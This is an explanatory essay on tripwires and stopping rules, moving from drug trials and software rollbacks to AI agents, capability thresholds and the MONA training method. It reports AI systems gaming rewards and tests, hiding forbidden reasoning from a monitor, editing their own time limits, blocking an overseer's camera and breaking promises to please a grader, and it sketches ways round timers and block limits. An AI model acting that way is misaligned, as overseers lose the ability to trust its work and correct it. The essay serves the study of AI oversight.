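In a long trial or a software release, someone may check for harm many times, and each check may produce an alarming result by chance. Suppose a harmless drug has a 5% chance of failing a statistical test when researchers check once, at the end. If they apply the same test at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first failure, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%. With enough checks, a false alarm becomes almost certain.

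Sequential tests correct for this by demanding stronger evidence. The statistician Abraham Wald developed one of the best known in the 1940s. It compares how well two possible rates of harm explain the results so far. If x of n people have come to harm, p₀ is an acceptable rate and p₁ is a dangerous one, the ratio is

Λ = (p₁/p₀)ˣ × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))ⁿ⁻ˣ

The trial halts when Λ reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm. If the true rate is p₀ or lower, the chance that Λ ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however often people check it.

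For example, let p₀ be 1%, p₁ be 20% and α be 5%, which puts the boundary at 20. Each person who comes to harm multiplies Λ by 20, and each person who doesn't multiplies it by about 0.81. The trial would halt if the first person came to harm, or if two of the first 16 or three of the first 31 did.

A long safe record makes this test slow to detect a change. After 100 people without harm, Λ is so small that nine in a row would have to come to harm before the trial halted. That may be reasonable for a drug, which stays the same, but not for an AI agent whose developer replaces the underlying model after the hundredth task. The company should restart the calculation at Λ = 1 whenever the model changes, and accept another 5% chance of a false alarm each time.

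Statistical rules also need someone to apply them. In many large drug trials, an independent data monitoring board of doctors and statisticians sees the results for each treatment, while the researchers do not know who is taking what. The board can recommend stopping the trial and can consider things that no formula covers, such as a new result from another trial.

In December 2006, Pfizer ended a trial of torcetrapib, a drug that raises "good" cholesterol, on the advice of the trial's monitoring board. Among roughly 15,000 patients, 82 of those taking the drug had died, compared with 51 of those not taking it. The drug was changing cholesterol as intended, so a board that watched only cholesterol would have seen no reason to stop the trial.

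The safety committees of first trials need not include outsiders. Bird and colleagues suggest that a written charter setting out independent membership and duties might help. An outsider might also have dismissed the blurred vision in Rennes, but would have had less reason to want the trial to continue. However, a board that meets every few months can't supervise an agent that takes hundreds of actions an hour.

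### Rolling back software automatically

Many software companies use a program to check whether a release has met a halting condition set in advance. They release the new version to a small share of users, and the program compares it with the old one. If the new version does much worse, the program returns everyone to the old version without waiting for a person to decide.

Suppose a website handles a million requests an hour and sends 1% of them to the new version. If the old version fails on 0.1% of requests, the company can expect about 10 failures among the new version's 10,000. It might set the threshold for a rollback at 30. A new version that fails on 0.5% of requests would produce about 50 failures and almost certainly trigger a rollback. One that fails on 0.15% would almost never reach the threshold, even though it would cause an extra 500 failures an hour if everyone used it. To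 catch it, the company would have to wait longer or send it more requests.

These tripwires usually measure crashes, error messages and delays, so a version that charged every customer twice but otherwise ran normally would not trigger them. If a program reads the measures every minute, a rule with a 1% chance of a false alarm at each reading would produce about 14 false alarms a day. Companies therefore need a sequential test, or a rule that fires only after several bad readings in a row.

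Rolling back can also make matters worse. On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty release sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

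Knight had put the new code on seven of its eight servers, and an old, defective function was still running on the eighth. When staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven, the old function started running on those as well. A company that plans to rely on a rollback should therefore test it beforehand, as it would test a backup.

### Halting an agent

When Claude Code's automated check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way. In case this doesn't work, Anthropic set a limit of three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, after which the agent has to ask the user to approve its actions.

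Halting at the first block would often interrupt people. At Gusto, a company that uses the automated check, about 10% of sessions include at least one block. The limit of three in a row can detect an agent that keeps trying to get past an obstacle, though presumably a single allowed action resets the count. The limit of twenty then catches agents that spread out their attempts.

But in very long sessions, most halts under the limit of twenty blocks may come from false alarms. If the check wrongly blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions, as an early version did, an agent doing nothing wrong will reach twenty blocks after about 5,000 actions on average. The total would be the same for an agent that tried twenty dangerous things in an hour. A limit on blocks per hundred actions would better distinguish the two.

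The weakest part of this tripwire is that it then hands the decision to a person. In Anthropic's own experiment, people caught far fewer dangerous commands than the check did, especially after many prompts. When an agent has just had three actions blocked, stopping it completely until someone has read the log seems safer than letting it resume with a prompt for each command. The tripwire also won't trigger if an agent causes harm through steps that each look permissible, because the check won't block any of them.

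The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's 2024 research agent, tried to extend the time limit on its own experiments. Passi and Singh cite this as an example of an agent reaching a result by bypassing a constraint.

The agent had an unfinished experiment and could edit the code, and raising the time limit is easier than speeding up a program, so a desire for more freedom isn't needed to explain what it did. The obvious remedy is to keep the timer somewhere the agent can't write to, such as a separate machine that cuts off the experiment when time runs out. The developers could also treat any attempt to change the limit as a tripwire. It would rarely give false alarms, because an agent seldom has a good reason to edit its own limits.

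An agent can still get around a timer that runs on another machine. With a one-hour limit, it could split a three-hour experiment into four parts, each within the limit. If training rewards finished experiments and gives nothing for halted ones, it will favour tricks like this even if nobody intended it. The developers could instead count computing time across the whole project.

Passi and Singh point out that a pause button helps only if the user can tell what the agent has done and when to pause it. They add that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent. This is a good reason to have a program check the tripwire whenever the danger can be measured, and to reserve human review for after it fires.

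### Anthropic's threshold for faster progress

Some AI companies set tripwires for their own models. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers name in advance the abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. To test for that ability, a company can ask novices to simulate the main steps, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds.

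Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI development. It applies if the company observes or expects such a speed-up. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

A tripwire that measures the speed of progress may fire too late if it has to wait for an observation. If a company progresses twice as fast as before and takes six months to confirm it, it will have made a year's progress at the old rate by the time the tripwire fires. Letting the tripwire fire on an expectation can avoid this delay, though it relies on the kind of forecast that tripwires are meant to replace. The tripwire might then fire too early, but that is a safer mistake than firing late, provided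 that the company can't also use its expectations to keep the tripwire from firing.

It is harder to say who can check the reading. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that measuring how much AI speeds up AI development requires direct evidence from inside the companies, because public tests can't reveal it. METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, had access to some of that evidence. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also thought Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

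METR's estimate came out five days before the filing, so an independent reader can add something. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, so the public has to trust METR's reading of it.

The threshold also doesn't seem to have stopped anything by itself. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei said the delay in training the company's next model was mainly to improve that model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The pause may be sensible, but a company that chooses its response after a threshold is crossed keeps much of the discretion that a tripwire should remove.

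### A limit on how well models predict text

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure that AI companies could share. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the word that actually comes next at position i, then over N words

L = −(1/N) × Σᵢ ln pᵢ and perplexity = eᴸ

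L is called the loss. (Models predict pieces of words, called tokens, but the principle is the same.) A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four words. A lower perplexity means better predictions, so a limit on capability is a minimum allowed perplexity.

Companies would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would cross each one only after people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published eight days later under the names of Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argues more broadly for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that safeguards would have to be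 in place before each step up.

The proposal to limit pre-training perplexity has an advantage over many tripwires because it specifies what must be true before work resumes. It also doesn't require anyone to predict which dangerous capability the next model will have. But Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that it has no adjudicator, so it is unclear who would read the measure.

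In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the proposal and published the company's own loss curve, but described three drawbacks. One is that the measure is easy to game. A company could, at almost no cost, change how it trains a model so that the loss looks worse while the model is no weaker, according to a Chinese news report's summary of the objection (凤凰网科技, *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应*, 2026).

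For example, a company could make its model put half of its probability on a symbol that never appears in the test. Every pᵢ would halve, so the perplexity would double, say from 4 to 8. Anyone using the model could ignore the symbol and double the other probabilities to recover the original predictions exactly. Larsen and colleagues describe an even cruder trick, a model that never outputs the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable.

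An auditor would easily spot either trick. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and give any model that looks suspicious extra training to bring out hidden abilities. They worry more about ambiguous cases. A company might have good reasons to change how it divides text into tokens, or to train the model to predict several tokens at once, and either change could also raise the model's perplexity.

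The more serious problem is that companies can get around a perplexity limit without cheating. Perplexity measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the reinforcement learning that follows. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit set between their losses would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

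Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress a perplexity limit would miss. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the capability of the best such models overall (margin of error 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies so directly to them, especially if they respond to the limit by putting more effort into improvements other than perplexity.

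A rule that halts work on one method can push people toward a more dangerous one. Kaplan expects such a shift toward reinforcement learning, and thinks it would be harmful because that method carries a greater risk of teaching models to act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Pachocki acknowledges that the measure doesn't count advances outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. Larsen and colleagues still favour adopting it, with a reasonable third party as adjudicator, because companies could improve a flawed standard over time. They also favour limiting the development of better training methods, because companies could otherwise accumulate unused improvements during a pause and make a sudden leap when it ended.

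This seems right if the limit is one of several tripwires. Kaplan would also track models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up research. The ability to evade monitoring should probably have the lowest threshold, because a model that has it can make the other measurements unreliable.

### Harms that nobody named

A stopping rule can catch a harm that nobody predicted if its trigger is broad enough. The expert committee on the Rennes trial strongly suspected that the drug had acted on something other than its intended target. A rule tied to that target would have missed this, but a rule to stop when one person is in hospital doesn't depend on knowing how the drug causes harm. The European guideline recommends similarly broad routine checks, such as blood pressure, heart traces, a neurological examination and asking volunteers how they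 feel, to detect effects unrelated to anything known about the drug.

Companies can monitor agents in a similar way. A specific alarm might fire when an agent tries to delete a customer database. A general one fires when the agent uses far more storage, money or computing time than expected, contacts an unfamiliar website, or asks for access to a system it hasn't used before. In one run, the AI Scientist saved a copy of its model after every training step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. Its developers probably hadn't written a rule against saving too many copies, but an alarm for unusual disk use would have caught the problem.

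Specific alarms show people what to look for and go off falsely less often than general ones, whose false alarms add up. If a company watches 30 measures, each with a 1% daily chance of a false alarm, it will have at least one false alarm on 26% of days.

Novelty makes false alarms much more common, because a novel strategy departs from the usual pattern even when it is harmless. An alarm that measured how unusual a Go move was, for example, would have fired at AlphaGo's Move 37. Suppose 1 in 100 strategies is harmful, and a general alarm fires for 90% of the harmful ones. If it also fires for 2% of harmless strategies in routine work, about 31% of alarms are real. If it fires for 60% of harmless strategies when they are novel, only 1.5% of alarms are real.

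Such an alarm may still justify a pause. If a pause costs £200 in staff time and would prevent a loss of £50,000, it pays for itself whenever the chance of harm is above 0.4%. In this example, the chance is 1.5% when the alarm fires and about 0.25% when it doesn't, so the company should pause after an alarm and continue otherwise. But staff would find nothing wrong in about 66 of every 67 pauses, and would probably soon stop looking carefully.

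Comparing the agent's actions with its own plan instead of with past work can reduce these false alarms. Before merging two databases, for example, an agent could state that it will read both, write to one, use 40 gigabytes of storage and send no emails. If it then contacts the payment provider, the work halts. A new strategy doesn't set off an alarm as long as the agent stays within the resources and access it asked for.

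An agent could ask for far more permissions than it needs, so that nothing it does counts as a departure from the plan. The approver can catch some of this before the work starts, because asking why a database merge needs permission to send emails takes much less skill than judging whether the merge will work.

But some harmful plans use no unusual resources or access. The library agent that emptied its queue by letting reservations lapse needed only two ordinary settings. To catch this, the library would have had to track a result that the agent was not rewarded for, such as how many reserved books readers took home each week. A rule to halt the agent if that number fell sharply would have worked even if nobody had thought about how long a letter takes to arrive.

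## Training agents to take only steps the overseer endorses in advance

A drop in the number of books taken home would expose the library agent's trick, but only after some readers had lost their reservations. Developers could instead train the agent so that it never learns the trick. During training, an overseer (a person or another system) scores the agent's steps. If the overseer gives credit only for what it can see is useful in each step, training gives the agent no incentive to learn plans the overseer can't follow.

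If an agent takes only steps its overseer endorses in advance, nobody has to approve a plan that nobody understands, but people lose whatever such plans might have achieved. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, illustrates the choice with an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently rule out a large part of what the AI could do.

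### Approval-directed agents

In 2014 Christiano proposed an agent, Arthur, that predicts how highly a human, Hugh, would rate each available action after thinking about it for a few hours, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, Arthur would play the move that Hugh would consider strongest, whereas an agent with the goal of winning would play the strongest move it could find.

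An action therefore has to look good to both Arthur and Hugh, so Arthur can do no better than the weaker of the two. But Christiano expected mistakes to do less damage this way. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur just works carelessly, whereas an agent with a badly specified goal has a reason to hide the problem from Hugh.

The ratings have to reflect what is at stake, though. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead always rates the detour 0.995, and rates crossing 1 if the bridge will hold and 0 if it will collapse, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur takes the detour.

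Christiano also worked on algorithms for building such agents. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* later reassessed the idea for readers who doubt those algorithms. It treats the idea as a separate foundation of the programme and warns that the idea sounds much simpler than it is.

### Two objectives

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned a similar idea into a training method called MONA, short for Myopic (short-sighted) Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Filan (2025), introducing an interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, describes it as optimising each action against a human's sense of whether the action is generally good.

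Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action aᵢ that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[Σⱼ₌ᵢ₊₁ᵀ γʲ⁻ⁱ r(sⱼ, aⱼ)]

MONA trains it to choose the action that maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here i is the current step and T is the last one. The state sᵢ is the situation the agent is in, such as the library's settings and the length of the queue, and r(sᵢ, aᵢ) is the reward for taking action aᵢ there. The sum covers the rewards of all later steps j, E averages over possible outcomes, and γ is the discount for delay. In MONA's objective, rᴵ is the immediate reward, usually the same as r, and the approval rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step helps later.

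Both objectives take the future into account, but in ordinary training the agent learns about it from what happened after similar steps, while in MONA it learns from the overseer's opinion of the step.

Suppose the library agent first chooses how to send notices and then how long to hold books, and is rewarded for a shorter queue after the second choice. Postal notices lead to a reward of 10, because the agent can then empty the queue with one-day holds, while email leads to 4. With γ at 0.99, ordinary training credits post with 9.9 and email with about 4, so the agent learns to use post. Under MONA, the first choice earns only the librarian's approval. A librarian who sees no point in slower notices might give email 3 and post 0, so the agent learns to use email even if the librarian doesn't suspect a trick.

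Developers already do something similar when they train chatbots on people's ratings of single replies. MONA extends this to agents that take many steps, and can also use rewards from the task itself.

### What the theorem rules out

An agent has a control incentive over something if it could score higher by controlling that thing directly. Farquhar and colleagues find these incentives by drawing a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. They prove that the agent has a control incentive over X if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through X, to a reward that the action is meant to maximise.

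In ordinary training, such chains run through the whole task:

aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

The agent therefore has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Under MONA, the agent doesn't choose aᵢ to maximise later rewards, so chains that end in those rewards give it no incentive. It has an incentive to control only the current state (which the diagram treats as affected by the action), the immediate reward and the current approval, so it gains nothing by making a later overseer easier to fool.

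The theorem still leaves the agent with an incentive to fool the current overseer into thinking well of a step, which is worrying when AI systems can out-argue champion debaters. Farquhar and colleagues say an agent could explain its step before the overseer rates it, but they acknowledge that this can make reward hacking within a single step more likely.

The theorem is also about what training rewards, which isn't always what the agent does. A short-sighted agent can take the first step of a reward hack because that step looks good for some other reason, and then finish the hack. Farquhar and colleagues also found that a shorter horizon doesn't always mean a lower score. In one of their toy problems, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

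An agent may also have habits it did not learn from MONA. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2020 objection by the alignment researcher Richard Ngo that a model can learn to pursue its own aims even when its training is myopic. If developers give a model a strong character, it might pursue a reward hack that MONA training did not reinforce.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. Both methods received the same scores and differed only in how those scores affected earlier steps.

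In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a short programming problem and then a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score was the share of tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. In ordinary training, but not under MONA, the program's score also counted towards the reward for writing the tests.

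After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. A program that really sorts the list is eight characters longer, which lowers the reward by 0.016. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but did much better on a separate set of thorough tests. Ten runs of each method gave this pattern.

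The setup was slightly artificial. The model was already so good at these problems that the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement through training.

In the second experiment, the same model summarised a made-up loan application and then decided from the summary alone whether to lend. It had to ignore the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. By design, nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while whether income exceeded expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1, so a model that followed the rule could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

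Ordinary training raised the model's score above 0.4 while the monitor found almost nothing, so the model was using nationality, the forbidden attribute, undetected. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its score fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference. An approver who looked only at the scores and the monitor's reports would have preferred the model from ordinary training.

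In the third task, the agent is supposed to push one box into a hole on a four-by-four grid. A camera monitors the hole and ends the game when it detects a box going in, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push both boxes in. Each box adds 1 to the agent's reward and each step subtracts 0.01, so the second box offsets 100 extra steps, twice the length of the longest game. Agents trained to look far ahead blocked the camera, while those trained with MONA pushed in one box and stopped. MONA also removed the behavior from a neural network that blocked the camera every time at the start of training.

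Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the grid-world result by analysing the data that Google DeepMind released. With ordinary training, the network cheated in 91.5% of games and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath did not repeat the full training for these figures, so the check is weaker than a replication.

In the grid world, the approval came from a calculation based on an agent that already behaved as intended. The experiment therefore shows that an agent will follow good advice, but not that a real overseer could give that advice. Heath replaced this ideal approval with a model that learned from examples to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated but behaved as intended in only 11.9% of games.

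This is very weak evidence of safety, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. Heath's best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. Training the approval model also required someone to know which example games involved cheating, but MONA is meant for cases where nobody can tell.

The two language experiments are better evidence because their overseers were clearly flawed. The scorer did not measure how much of each problem the tests covered, and the monitor did not detect the use of nationality, yet MONA still prevented the hack. But each task had only two steps, and Farquhar and colleagues designed both to provoke this kind of cheating. In a fourth task, a series of auctions, two agents could secretly agree on who would win. Under ordinary training the agents never settled on such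 a deal, so the task could not show whether MONA would prevent one.

### Rating a step before or after its results

Rating a step without waiting to see what it leads to seems wasteful. Some researchers have proposed hindsight feedback, in which raters see a simulated result before they score a chatbot's advice. This can help reduce flattery. A customer is pleased to hear that a laptop will run a certain game, but would give the advice a low score after learning that the game won't start.

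Judging an agent's steps in hindsight works badly when the result is misleading. A rater who saw only that the library's queue had emptied would reward the agent's trick of switching to postal notices, but a rater who evaluated the switch beforehand would probably ask what it was for.

Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when MONA's approval depends on results. In the loan task, they gave each summary to a copy of the model that no longer learned, had the copy make the decision, and used the reward for that decision as approval for the summary. The agent could no longer coordinate with its own later decisions, but it quickly learned to make the copy's decisions depend on nationality, so multi-step reward hacking returned.

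They set out six ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer decides | What the agent can learn |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and asks whether the step would help | Only steps that fit a plan the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what it does next | Plans the overseer can follow but might not have thought of |
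| Asks a better predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team | Plans the predictor can follow, including hacks that the predictor doesn't mention |
| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or in reality, and scores the result | Ways to nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator and scores the result | Almost anything ordinary training could teach, except tricks that depend on what the simulator leaves out |
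| Lets the agent finish the task in reality and scores the result | The same as ordinary training |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second way to be right in many cases, and they used it in the language experiments. People can often judge a plan they could not have devised, and the second way takes advantage of this.

The order of the table suggests that better forecasts are not always safer. A predictor that predicted every result perfectly would give high approval to any step that led to a high reward, including the first step of a reward hack. The agent would then have much the same incentives as in ordinary training. MONA is safer when the overseer approves of a step for reasons a person can understand, even if some of the forecasts behind those reasons are wrong.

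### Committees and markets as overseers

Approval during training can be slow. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that it could come from prediction markets, tournaments or entire research projects. A developer could therefore ask people like those on ethics committees and grant panels to rate an agent's proposed steps long before the agent does any real work.

A prediction market, where people bet on what will happen, could lead the overseer to approve a step that breaks a rule. In the loan task, traders might notice that the agent was using nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and bet on it without telling anyone about the violation. The overseer would see that the market strongly favoured a high reward and approve the step. To avoid this, the overseer would have to ask whether the step was acceptable as well as whether it would score well. Ethics committees have an advantage here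 because they already ask something like the first question.

But training needs far more ratings than a committee can provide. The programming experiment used batches of 16 attempts, so 500 rounds involved up to 8,000 attempts. At an hour per attempt, rating them would take one person about four years. A developer would probably have the committee rate a sample and train a model to imitate its ratings, which would bring back the difficulty of learning approval from examples.

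Disagreement between reviewers may be less of a problem in training than for a single grant, because training averages over thousands of ratings. In the grid world, agents could still learn the intended behaviour from quite noisy approval if they looked a few more steps ahead.

A bias that reviewers share won't cancel out. Grant reviewers tend to mark novel proposals down, so an agent trained on their approval would learn to avoid novelty, even where it was harmless. This would be harder to notice than a committee's refusals, because the agent may never write an unusual proposal at all. When a panel rejects one, the proposal still exists, and someone can appeal or try another funder.

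### What MONA leaves out and what it costs

MONA doesn't prevent a reward hack that takes only one step. In the programming task, for example, the agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. A chatbot can also flatter its user in a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues recommend combining MONA with better ways of judging single steps, which they consider an easier problem because there is less to examine.

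Whether a hack takes one step or several can depend on the starting point. If the library already sent all its notices by post, cutting the hold to one day would empty the queue by itself. A MONA agent could learn to do that unless the librarian noticed the problem and gave the step a low score.

Someone also has to decide how big a step is. Early critics of approval-directed agents pointed out that a single action could take control of the ratings. Christiano proposed making actions too small to contain a whole plan for doing so. Farquhar and colleagues likewise say that a step should be safely smaller than one that could do unacceptable harm, and small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. For a programming agent, "run this program" may look like one step, but the program could delete thousands of files. Nobody knows how small a step would have to be for an agent much more capable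 than people.

Designers can also let the agent count the rewards of the next few steps and ignore all later ones. A strict cut-off is safer than a steep discount, because a large enough later reward can outweigh the discount. In the grid world, looking further ahead made agents better at the task but also more likely to block the camera. When blocking the camera took more boxes, and therefore more steps, agents could safely look further ahead. Outside a toy world, nobody knows how many steps the shortest reward hack takes.

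MONA's agents can outperform the people who train them. Suppose the approval for a step equals the reward an expert would earn by taking over afterwards. At every step, the agent picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and approval. The expert's own choice is always one of the options, so the agent does at least as well as the expert overall. For example, a chess master who could judge any position accurately could train a program to play better than the master.

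Endorsing a move in advance requires an expert who can recognise a good position, but leading players thought the position after AlphaGo's Move 37 was bad. Farquhar and colleagues say the move would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA. An agent trained this way gives up strategies that nobody understands, including brilliant ones.

Whether this is worth it depends on how many of those strategies are harmful. Suppose a share q of them are, and that a harmful one costs L while a good one gains G. Giving them all up makes sense if

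qL > (1 − q)G

If 1% of the strategies MONA rules out are harmful, the loss from a harmful one (L) has to be more than 99 times the gain from a harmless one (G) for MONA to be worthwhile. MONA would be a poor choice in Go, where a bad strategy only loses a game. For an agent with access to a live payment system, a loss 99 times as large as the usual gain is easy to imagine. Nobody knows the harmful share (q), though it should be higher for an agent that has trained hard on a flawed reward, because such training favours strategies that exploit the flaw.

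In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA to train the AI systems of the time. They thought developers could still notice most reward hacking and fix it before it did serious harm, but expected this to become harder as agents improved. They made an exception for cases where even a low rate of disguised failures would be intolerable and nobody trusted the monitor to catch them all. They compared training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. The increase in unmentioned shortcuts in Google's accidental training run fits this comparison.

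### Learning to please the grader

A model that earns high ratings may have learned to do what people want, or to do whatever the grader rewards. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards what people want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training.

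The researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The documents taught one copy that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and taught the other copy the reverse. They described what each party wanted but not how any AI behaved, so the model had no example to imitate. The researchers kept these claims out of the prompt because a capable model might recognise a test and behave differently.

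Each copy then faced a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. It could finish the task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

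The late version was therefore more honest than the other when it believed the grader wanted honesty, and far less honest when it believed the opposite. In one example selected by Højmark and colleagues, it recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader only runs tests, and broke its promise.

They also tested harmless preferences, such as for single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader on average, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they hadn't just become more suggestible. On two of the four main sets, though, the increase was smaller and the evidence was mixed.

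The finding comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. A separate comparison supports the finding. When Redwood Research trained the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a way that led it to cheat on programming tests, the model's average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. The shift for another model, Kimi K2.5, rose only from 2 to 15 points.

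This matters for MONA because approval is part of the reward. An agent that tries to please its overseer is doing what training rewards, which is fine as long as the overseer's ratings match what people want. MONA also limits what such an agent can gain, since the agent gets no reward now for arranging better ratings later.

After training, the agent may work where nobody is rating it, or where it believes that someone else's ratings count. It should behave much as before if it learned to value the overseer's reasons, but it may not if it learned only to earn approval. A perfect training record can't show which it learned, and neither can the theorem, which covers the incentives during training but not what the agent learned from them.

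Højmark and colleagues didn't test MONA. They suspect that rewarding results is the main cause of grader-pleasing, so MONA might reduce it. But it might instead make the overseer's opinion even more important to the agent. Researchers could find out by training one copy of a model with MONA and another with ordinary reinforcement learning, then giving both copies the invented documents and the promise. If the MONA copy's honesty depended as much as the other's on what it believed the grader wanted, its training on approval would be a poor reason to trust it unsupervised.
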